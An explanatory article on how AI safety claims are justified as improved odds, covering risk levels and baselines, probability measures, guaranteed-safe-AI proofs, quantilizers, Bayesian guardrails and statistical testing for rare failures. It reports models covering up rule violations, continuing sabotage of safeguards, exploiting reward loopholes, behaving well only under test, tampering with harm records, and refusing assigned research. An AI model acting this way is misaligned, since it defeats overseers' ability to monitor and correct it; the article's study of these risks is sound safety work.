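# Justifying AI safety claims stated as improved odds rather than guarantees

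## What a claim of improved odds says

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. This includes harm from people who misuse a system, for instance to break into computer networks, and harm from misalignment, where a system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend and would not accept. Researchers have proposed many measures against both, such as new training methods, tests before release, and software that monitors a system while it runs.

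People who propose AI safety measures usually make an improved-odds claim, which means they say a measure makes a good outcome more likely but don't promise that outcome. A guarantee is a much stronger claim that, if listed assumptions hold, a specified harm cannot happen or stays below a proven bound. Some researchers want to build AI systems with proven guarantees, but nearly everything developers now publish about the safety of their models is a claim about odds.

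### Why developers rarely offer guarantees

Developers create a modern AI model by adjusting the internal numbers of a large neural network, first on huge amounts of text and then on tasks with rewards. The model's behaviour results from this process, and nobody writes it line by line. Developers can test the model afterwards, but only in a sample of the situations it will meet.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, is frank about what this leaves open. Unwanted patterns of behaviour can survive from the early training on text, or arise by accident from data in which each item looks harmless. Anthropic conceded that it is hard to be sure later training has suppressed all of them in every situation where people might use the model. It had also searched its training tasks in advance for loopholes that would let a model earn reward without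 doing the work. It found many, but some faulty tasks still got into training.

Testing had a similar gap. Early versions of the same model sometimes took reckless actions during long sessions on networked computers. Anthropic explained in the model's system card, its published description of the model and its tests, that its automated audits struggled to imitate such sessions. When the company first let its own staff use the model, it did not know how severe the problem could be.

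Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) study safety cases in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim in their example is that deploying a certain AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They write that developers cannot make that claim unequivocally, and that the same is true of most practical safety cases, so a reader still has to ask how likely the claim is to be true.

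### Levels, changes and rankings

Safety claims come in three forms, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing. A level claim gives the size of a risk ("the risk is very low"). A change claim gives the effect of a measure ("this lowers the risk from a to b"). A ranking orders things by safety ("this is safer than that").

Level claims are the hardest to support with evidence. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. To support such a conclusion, an assessor has to identify every serious route to catastrophe and show that each is improbable. Overlooking one route can make the stated level wrong, however well the assessor has studied the others.

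A claim that a safety measure improves the odds needs a comparison of the same system with and without the measure, with everything else as equal as possible. It does not need a complete list of the ways things could go wrong. If monitoring software catches half of the sabotage attempts in a fair trial, that is evidence of its effect on attempts of that kind, even if nobody knows how many attempts to expect in real use.

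Two candidates can be ranked by putting both through the same test and seeing which does better, but the test has to measure the thing the ranking is about. A model that scores better on alignment may still pose more risk, as Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, on nearly every dimension it could measure, but judged in the same paragraph that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger by leading them up harder and more remote climbs.

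These claims are compatible because tests of how a model tends to behave can support a ranking by alignment but not by risk. Risk also depends on how much damage the model could do when it misbehaves, what jobs people give it and how closely they watch it. The *Alignment Risk Update* of the same month gives both a level and a ranking in the phrase "very low, but higher than for previous models", and a reader who remembers only half of it will misunderstand the risk.

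When developers state risk levels in words, one wrong word can hide a change in their assessment. The executive summary of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, gave the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. In its *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its assessment from very low to low. Anyone who had read only the uncorrected summary would have seen "low" both times and missed the change. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, use a finer scale, with separate levels for "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

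### The baseline

Every claim that a measure changes the odds has a baseline, which is what would happen without the measure. People often leave the baseline unstated, and then two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether things got better.

Whether Claude Mythos Preview counts as an improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with early versions of the model, and adjusted the training several times in response. Later versions look like a real improvement over those early ones, though the evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison would give, since later versions may have been given different tasks or spent less time in use. But Anthropic judged that the risk was higher than with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, which did more modest jobs under closer supervision.

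The size of a proportional change also depends on the baseline. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic says it prioritizes threats that could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of major harm from future AI systems, and gives the example of a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. A 50% increase adds half a percentage point if that likelihood starts at 1%, and ten percentage points if it starts at 20%.

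### Points, ratios and odds

Suppose a measure raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%, a gain of ten percentage points. The chance of failure drops from 50% to 40%, so the measure cuts the risk by a fifth. If another measure raises the chance of a good outcome from 98% to 99%, the gain is only one point, but the chance of failure drops from 2% to 1%, which cuts the risk in half.

Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are another way to measure improvement. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. A 98% chance is odds of 49 (98 divided by 2) and a 99% chance is odds of 99, so the one-point gain slightly more than doubles the odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit.

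| Chance of a good outcome | Points added | Cut in the risk of failure | Odds | Log-odds added (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 1 to 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 49 to 99 | 1.01 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | about 1% | 0.010 to 0.020 | 1.01 |

The step from 50% to 60% is ten times as large as the step from 98% to 99% in percentage points, but it is smaller when measured by the proportional cut in risk or by log-odds. These last two measures can also differ, as the bottom row shows. Going from 1% to 2% removes almost none of the risk, but it raises the log-odds as much as going from 98% to 99%.

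All of these figures are correct, but they have different uses. Percentage points show how many more successes to expect. Over a thousand repetitions, going from 50% to 60% yields a hundred more, and going from 98% to 99% yields ten more. The relative cut in risk is useful for judging a safeguard, because a filter that stops half of all attacks does so whether attacks are common or rare. Log-odds are useful for adding up successive steps. If two measures each double the odds, a 50% chance rises to 67% and then to 80%, and the two gains are equal in log-odds even though they differ in percentage points. Some writers also value whole projects in log-odds.

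Published safety results often give only the relative figure. In adversarial tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the rate at which testers got the model to help with misuse fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate Anthropic described as already very low. If the old rate was 2%, that is a drop of more than one percentage point; if it was 0.2%, the drop may be little more than 0.1 points. The same summary also reports that the model was more than twice as likely as previous models to continue sabotaging its safeguards when outside testers opened a conversation with invented earlier turns in which it had already begun to do so. The halving and the doubling don't cancel out, because they start from different rates and concern different harms.

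### Frequency, belief and ignorance

"Chance" has more than one meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), philosophers recognise three main concepts of probability. The first is physical and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, as when a radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years. The second is a person's degree of confidence, as when someone thinks it will probably rain in Canberra this week. The third is the support that evidence gives to a statement, as seismological data might support the claim that California will have a major earthquake this decade. The usual mathematical rules let us calculate new probabilities from existing ones, but they don't supply the starting probabilities, except in the trivial cases of 0 and 1.

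In AI safety, probability most often means either a frequency, which is a version of the physical concept, or a degree of belief. For example, Anthropic's monitoring software found clear cases of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview covering up a rule violation in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its programming tool. This is a frequency, because the cases can be counted. The count covers only that tool and its users, and Anthropic warned that the rate might be higher in other settings. The August 2026 *Risk Report*, by contrast, states a degree of belief when it says that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in its models. A given model either has such a flaw or does not, so there are no repeated cases to count, and "very unlikely" has to express how strongly the assessors believe the flaw is absent.

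Engineers make a related distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about the world. TU Delft's textbook page *Uncertainty Classification* gives an example of the epistemic kind. Someone who has measured the width of a river at five places over a few kilometres can only guess the width in between, and more measurements would reduce the uncertainty. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not.

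In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind load on a building. Gusts are random, but engineers estimate their long-run statistics from past data, so their description of the randomness rests on limited knowledge. Earthquake specialists take care to keep the two separate. The US National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter reviewing one method of estimating seismic hazard, notes that the method's designers wanted analysts to carry the uncertainty from their limited knowledge through the whole calculation and show it to users. Handling uncertainty takes much, if not most, of the effort in such a study.

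For AI, whether a probability reflects randomness or ignorance can matter more than its size. Imagine a company that installs a thousand copies of one model, each with a "1% chance" of causing an accident. If the 1% reflects randomness that is independent for each copy, the company should expect about ten accidents and can prepare for them. If it reflects ignorance about whether all the copies share a flaw that always causes an accident, there will be either no accidents or a thousand. The average is ten in both cases. Investigation could reveal whether the shared flaw exists, but not which copies would have random accidents.

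A risk level can also move because knowledge has changed. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment from very low to low, citing its own increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. On the company's automated audit, meanwhile, the new model showed less misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Mythos 5, though slightly more than Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

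### Confidence in the argument

A claim may include a probability, as in "the chance of harm is at most 1%". The argument for that claim may be mistaken, so confidence in the claim is separate from the 1%. Confidence is the degree of belief, expressed as a probability, that a claim supported by an argument is true.

Barrett and colleagues admit that this is confusing and explain it with a weather forecast. A forecaster expects sun all day tomorrow. In the past, one in twenty of the forecaster's predictions of sun was wrong. If that record is a fair guide to future forecasts, the forecaster can predict sun and state 95% confidence in that forecast. The 95% describes the process of forecasting and the reasoning behind it, so it would apply just as well to a forecast that was itself a probability. The developer of a new sort of AI system has less basis for such a figure, though, because a forecaster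 has many similar past forecasts to check and the developer has few or no comparable cases.

In their notation, the belief that a deployed system will be safe is a function of the probability of safety stated in the claim and the confidence in the argument for it. They don't specify the function, but they describe a tradeoff between the strength of the claim and confidence in the argument. A developer can make a strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, and accept lower confidence in the argument, or claim only that the chance of harm above a certain size is no more than some percentage, which the developer may be able to argue for with more confidence.

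Suppose a developer claims that harm is impossible, and the claim deserves 90% confidence. In the worst case, harm is certain if the claim is false, so a cautious reader could put the chance of harm as high as 10%. Suppose the developer claims instead that the chance of harm is at most 1%, and this claim deserves 95% confidence. The worst case is now 95% of 1%, plus the 5% chance that the claim is false, or about 6%, so the reader is better off with the weaker claim. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% lowers the worst case only to about 5.1%. Keeping the limit at 1% and raising confidence to 99% lowers it to about 2%.

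Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much checking each level of risk requires, so an engineer can support a claimed probability indirectly by showing that the work met the standard. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for the most advanced AI systems, so developers had to decide for themselves how much checking was enough.

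## Mathematical bounds on the probability of harm

A proof can set an upper bound on the probability of harm without a record of past accidents. The bound can be no more reliable than the proof's assumptions about the system and the world.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an ambitious three-part plan for building AI systems that come with such proofs. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The AI itself can stay a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs one at a time.

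For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked rulebook that covers collisions and lawful driving. The world model would describe the car's other components, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other people. While the car drives, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold and, if they don't, switch to a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the grades.

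| Part | Low grade | Middle grade | High grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models verified as sound simplifications of physical law |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of a pool of human judges | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
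| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proven bound on the probability of failure |

They count only verifiers at level 8 or above as giving strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier may stop before it has covered every input, but it comes with a formula for how much remains.

Ordinary testing sits near the bottom of this scale, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that it can't be enough where the stakes are high. Testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. And test results only carry over if the inputs in real use resemble those in the tests, which a model could exploit by behaving well only when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues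 compare AI to bridges, where about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, since structural engineers use estimates and safety margins and don't prove that a bridge will stand.

Even a perfect proof supports only a probability of safety in the real world, because the world model it relies on may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest case in a footnote. Suppose a verifier proves that a system will stay safe for n steps according to the world model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The proof then justifies at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confidence that the system will actually stay safe. If n is 1,000, this bound is 99.9% when ε is one in a million, but only 37%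 when ε is one in a thousand. The system may be safer than the bound suggests, since an error in the model need not lead to harm, but the proof gives no reason to think so. Someone also has to estimate ε by other means, because the proof is the same in both cases.

### Quantilizers

Harm is also hard to specify formally, so developers tend to use a substitute that is easier to measure. The substitute may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a capable system starts optimising against the substitute.

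Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a bound that doesn't require a definition of harm, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designers start with a distribution of actions that they trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, picks at random from the fraction q of this distribution that scores best on its goal, whereas an ordinary optimiser would search for the highest-scoring action, however strange.

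The bound takes only a few lines to derive. Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top ones that together hold a fraction q of the probability, and discards the rest. To make the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again, it has to divide them by q. (If an action straddles the cutoff, it gets less than this.) So the quantilizer's probability of taking any action, Q(a), obeys

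Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any amount from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the trusted distribution's expected harm. The first is therefore at most 1/q times the second, for any c.

Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely actions causes a catastrophe, so the base rate is one in a million. With q = 1%, the quantilizer chooses among the top 10,000 actions. In the worst case, the catastrophic action is one of those, and the quantilizer has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it. An ordinary optimiser would choose that action every time if it had the highest score.

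This is an upper limit on how much worse the agent can be than the trusted distribution. It does not measure how safe the trusted distribution is, so the designers need another source for the one-in-a-million figure. That figure must also hold for the distribution the agent uses, which will usually be a model trained to predict people rather than the people themselves.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows the risk of using a learned predictor in place of a trusted person's actual behaviour. It studies a related safeguard, common in language models, that trains for reward but penalises moving too far from a base model that only predicts. The paper proves that this penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the base model is a learned predictor of trusted behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor is uncertain what the trusted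 person would do, so it leaves some probability on actions that the person would never take. The systems of 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure, but an experiment on a language model gave some evidence that the result matters in practice. Prediction errors also weaken the bound for a quantilizer. If a person would take a catastrophic action one time in a million but the predictor puts it at one in a thousand, the bound at q = 1% rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten.

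The derivation also assumes that harm can't be negative. Ordinary actions often do harm that their benefits make up for, and a quantilizer might keep the harm and lose the benefits. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the effects missing from the agent's goal can be good as well as bad, with the good ones capped at c, the guarantee gets worse by (1/q − 1) times c. At q = 1% that is 99 times the cap, and if the good effects have no cap, there is no guarantee.

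Repetition weakens the bound too. If a catastrophe takes three decisions and the agent quantilizes each one separately at 1%, the factor of 100 applies three times and becomes a million. A combination of choices that the trusted distribution would produce once in a million tries then has a probability bound of 1, which rules nothing out. The agent could avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but that requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

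Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks, each with a flawed goal. In all three, agents trained purely to maximise the flawed goal found a way to game it, and the quantilizers did better than those agents on the true goal. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on one task, which involved a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

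Developers already use something close to a quantilizer when they draw N answers from a language model and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest. An answer can win only if it is among the N draws, so its chance of winning is at most N times its original probability. Choosing the best of 100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1%. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), this method comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. But the limit loosens as N grows, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes how the winning answers become less typical and their true quality can fall even as their scores rise.

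### Bounds that allow for not knowing which theory is true

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) relies on a list of candidate theories about how the world works, rather than on trusted behaviour as a quantilizer does. It examines how to bound the probability of harm from a proposed action when nobody knows which theory is true. A guardrail could then block any action whose bound was too high.

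Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee. Each member has a different theory that fits the evidence, and one unknown member is right. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the danger, the others may outweigh the member who is right. If it always goes with the most worried member, it can never underestimate the danger, but one member with a far-fetched theory can block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider how plausible each theory is. In Bayesian statistics, a theory's plausibility given the data (its posterior) is proportional to its plausibility beforehand (its prior) times the probability it assigned to that data.

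The simplest result is for observations that are independent draws from one fixed process. The cautious theory is defined as the one with the largest product of its posterior probability and the probability of harm it assigns to the action. With enough data, the true theory will have the highest posterior. From then on, another theory can have a larger product only if it assigns a higher probability of harm, so the cautious theory's estimate is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

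This works only if the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The theorem also establishes that some amount of data is enough, but not how much.

An agent's actions affect what it later observes, so its observations are not independent draws. Bengio and colleagues prove a separate result for this case. They rank the theories by posterior probability and shortlist each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the shortlist at every step, and the highest estimate of harm on the shortlist is always an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

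Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows its prior, and choosing α involves a guess. Bengio and colleagues found in a small experiment that a cautious guess can reduce the reward an agent earns. Their agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and an explosion ended the game if a reward went above a threshold. There were 1,024 candidate theories, all equally likely at the start, so a ceiling that holds with 95% probability needs an α below about 1 in 20,000. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little, while an α close to 1 led the guardrail to reject little and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories.

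A limit on each action can also allow a lot of harm over time. One guardrail in the experiment had access to the true probabilities and blocked every action with more than a 10% chance of an explosion. The agent it protected still died often. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying.

Another difficulty is that the system learns about harm from records. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of data can separate them. If the records ever go wrong, the theory about records will fit the data better, and an agent could then look safe by interfering with the records. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to make α small enough that both theories will probably stay on the shortlist until the records first fail. If the true theory counts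 tampering as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt.

How to compute these bounds at a realistic scale also remains an open question. A neural network would have to approximate the posteriors, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. The 1 − δ in the theorem doesn't cover such errors, or the possibility that the true theory is not among the candidates.

### Can anyone specify and model the physical world?

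Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that symbols will not describe the physical world well enough, at least in the near term. For example, engineers used formal verification to prove that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of certain flaws in its code. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even whether a faulty transistor might stop the computer.

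The threats that most worry AI safety researchers are harder to model than a landing. One proposal is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. Dickson thinks the proof would require simulating a virus in a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Somebody would also have to measure the body's starting state and show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

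A commenter on Dickson's post replied that he was attacking a much broader claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Their example was a synthesizer that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, and checking an order against a list doesn't require a simulated body. This reply works for the synthesizer, but the narrower guarantee protects against much less, because a machine that refuses every pathogen on a list may still make a new one. Max Tegmark of MIT, a co-author of the plan, gave an even narrower example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated method extracted an algorithm for addition from a neural network and rewrote it as ordinary code. The researchers could then prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, which is a strong guarantee because addition has an exact specification.

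Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the broader objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty and allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting what any one person will do. They add that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That is right, but it doesn't show that the resulting bound will be tight enough to use. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because a dangerous system has to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to account for every relevant way things could go wrong.

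In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young goes further than Dickson and argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. As part of this argument, Young proves that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But computers routinely solve many practical cases of such problems, so this result alone doesn't rule out useful verification.

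Much of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson says the claims would be much more reasonable if researchers only wanted rough estimates of failure rates, although he finds an estimate far less interesting than a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Dickson's own figures show how much a partial proof can help. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk of failure. If verification removed all of the software risk and changed nothing else, the chance of success would rise from 50% to 60%, which is a large improvement but nowhere near a guarantee of a safe landing.

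### The research programme in 2026

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

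ARIA's programme has since dropped its plan to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. Nora Ammann, the new director, wrote in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

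The programme now builds tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs, and it is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Formal verification has its best record in software. Ammann points to an earlier US military programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. Success here would make it harder for an AI, or a person using one, to break into important systems, but it would be much weaker evidence that anyone can bound the harm from an AI's advice or plans. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, and some researchers still pursue the wider aim. For example, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned world models that a verifier can analyse and whose simplification errors researchers can measure.

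### What machine-checked proof changes

AI systems have meanwhile learned to write proofs that a computer can check step by step. An early success was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for finding proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

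People can rely on such a proof without reading it line by line or trusting the AI that wrote it, as long as they trust the proof checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues note can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. In 2024 they identified the need for highly specialised labour as a major obstacle to verifying even simple properties of software. They hoped AI would take over much of that work, which has since happened.

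But an Olympiad problem has an exact statement that mathematicians agree on, while there is no agreed statement of what it means for an AI system to cause no serious harm. If a specification leaves out some kind of harm, even a flawless proof won't cover it. A proof checker also can't determine whether a world model matches the world.

Proofs that are easy to produce may still help people write better specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could look for cases where two candidate specifications conflict, so that people can see how they differ. People would still have to choose between them. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, the need for trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and ARIA is funding tools that show human reviewers the edge cases and hidden assumptions in specifications.

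## What test results can show about rare failures

When nobody can state exactly what a system must never do, developers can still run it many times and count the failures. This works well if failures are common. A model that fails 30 of 100 test tasks probably has a failure rate between about 22% and 40% on tasks of that kind. But the failures that worry AI safety researchers most should be so rare that a test shows none, and a count of zero is harder to interpret.

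### The rule of three

Suppose every trial has the same unknown probability p of failure, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually treat a clean record as too lucky to believe if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the largest p they can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

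p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million such trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials to reach one in a million.

The 95% describes the test method. A system whose true failure rate is above the bound will pass such a test less than one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system's rate is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

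In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report no confirmed sabotage of safety research by any of the four models they tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed the method, which places a model in simulated scenarios as a research assistant inside an AI company. Even 300 runs without sabotage would be compatible with a sabotage rate of one in a hundred. Two of the models also frequently refused to engage with the research. A model that declines the work has little chance to sabotage it, so those runs shouldn't count fully towards the sample size, n.

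Even an upper bound of one in a million on a model's failure rate can be too loose, because that rate would mean a thousand failures in every billion queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

### Why engineers could not test their way to ultra-low rates

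Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, thought this was reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they doubted that anyone could show that complex software met the requirement.

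In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long the testing would take. They assumed a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

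Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

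Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a thousand failure-free hours of testing justify an even chance of a thousand more. Justifying an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing. They also warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it might make the system. This is a greater concern for AI, because further training changes the same network that produces all of a model's other behaviour.

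Unlike the engineers of 1993, AI developers can cheaply run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would run for a total of ten billion hours in about fourteen months. Butler and Finelli noted that testing could work for a slow system that testers can run much faster than real time. They added that someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

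### Starting from a belief that the system is flawless

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that tests can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but says the bound isn't low enough in practice for systems like avionics. To claim a lower rate, an assessor has to use other evidence, such as how carefully the developers built the system. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor include that evidence without overstating what they know.

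Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered an expert who can state a claim about a system's failure probability and their confidence in it, but little else. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes the conservative version, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then takes the worst answer from all the priors that fit those beliefs.

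Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system is flawless, meaning that its failure probability is exactly zero, and has no idea how bad it is otherwise. Call the failure probability of the flawed version q. After n clean trials, the expected probability of failure on the next trial is

0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ].

The assessor doesn't know q and so assumes whichever value makes this largest. It is small when q is high, because a system that fails one time in ten would almost never pass 1,000 trials. It is also small when q is tiny, because such a system would pass the test but hardly ever fail in use. The worst value of q is close to 1/n.

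For 1,000 clean trials, the worst q is about 0.00104. A system with that q has a 35% chance of passing the whole test, so passing lowers the probability that the system is flawed from 10% to about 3.8%. Multiplying 3.8% by q gives an expected failure probability of about 4 in 100,000. An assessor who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would expect about one in 1,000 after the same test, which is 25 times higher.

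Spreading the 10% of doubt over many values of q can't give a worse answer than putting it all at the worst single value. Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, used the same kind of worst case, with all the doubt at a single failure rate, to make predictions about long periods of operation.

The table gives the worst-case expected failure probability for other starting beliefs.

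| Prior belief that the system is flawless | After 1,000 clean trials | After 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 in 100,000 | 2.8 in 100,000 |
| 90% | 3.9 in 100,000 | 0.39 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 0.37 in 100,000 | 0.037 in 100,000 |

Running ten times as many trials has about the same effect as cutting the initial doubt from 10% to 1%.

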